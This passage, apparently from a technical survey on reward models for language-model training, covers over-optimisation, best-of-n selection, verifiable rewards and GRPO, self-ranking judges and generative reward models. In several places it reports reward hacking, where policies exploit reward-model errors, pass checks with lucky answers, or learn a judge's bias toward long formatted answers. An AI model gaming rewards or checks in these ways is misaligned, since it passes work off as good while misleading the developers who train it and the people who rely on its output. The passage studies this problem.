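Researchers in 2025 still treated over-optimisation as unsolved. Dou and colleagues list vulnerability to reward hacking among the main weaknesses of reward models trained on human preferences, and they developed POLAR pre-training partly in response. Zhang's team found that training one network on both ratings and comparisons made its score harder to exploit. These results suggest that better reward models delay over-optimisation, but they do not show that any reward model withstands unlimited optimisation.

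Swamy's experiments also compared an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without the starting model. Each was used to pick the best of n candidate summaries. As n grew, the ranking of the reward models by the quality of their picks came to match exactly their ranking on ordinary held-out comparisons. Ordinary test accuracy can therefore help to predict which reward model will do better under moderate selection pressure. However, best-of-n selection moves the policy only a little, so the finding may not carry over to long reinforcement learning runs.

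### Rewards from automatic checkers

Where a program can check the answer, developers don't need a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward a mathematical solution for reaching the known answer, or code for passing its tests. Dou and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model as an example. The reward is a binary label, as in a verifier's training data, but developers use it to train the policy directly rather than first training a model to predict it.

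A common algorithm for this is GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Wu and colleagues give the weight of attempt i as

A_i = (R_i − μ) / s,

where R_i is its reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. Then μ = 0.25 and s = 0.43, so each pass gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its weight rises to 2.65, so rare successes have a larger effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the rewards teach the policy nothing.

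The self-ranking method of Wu and colleagues restores a learning signal when every attempt fails. Its judge receives the commands each attempt ran and their results, but not the reasoning, so a confident explanation cannot influence its comparisons. Every passing attempt still receives a higher reward than any failed one, which limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting errors in those comparisons.

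The 14-billion-parameter model's gain on SWE-bench Verified carried over to SWE-bench-Live, another set of software problems, where its accuracy rose from 6.3% to 8.1%. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved at least once in three attempts also rose, from 46.6% to 48.0%. These modest gains came from attempts the model had already made, though judging them took extra computation.

Lucky answers remain a problem because reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes the check. Using a checker removes the errors of a learned score only to the extent that passing the check is the same as doing the task well.

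### Judgements where no program can check

In writing, translation and most advice, good answers are hard to identify with rules. Dou and colleagues describe two kinds of model that can supply the reward instead. Their own model, POLAR, is the conventional kind, which outputs a score, although it also takes a reference answer as input. Many questions in the 20 benchmarks they used to test its rewards have checkable answers, so the gains there are weaker evidence of improvement in writing or advice.

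The other kind is a generative reward model, a language model that gives its judgement as text. It might write that answer C confuses the Moon's phases with an eclipse, and end with a grade or a preferred answer. The training program extracts the grade or preference and uses it as the reward. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one specially, as the LeanPRM team did for mathematical proofs.

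A developer can inspect a written judgement when a reward looks wrong, although in Wang's experiments writing explanations slightly lowered a judge's accuracy. Dou and colleagues write that generative reward models reflect the biases of the language model behind them. If that model favours long answers with headings, a policy trained on its judgements can learn to write them, just as it could with an ordinary reward model.
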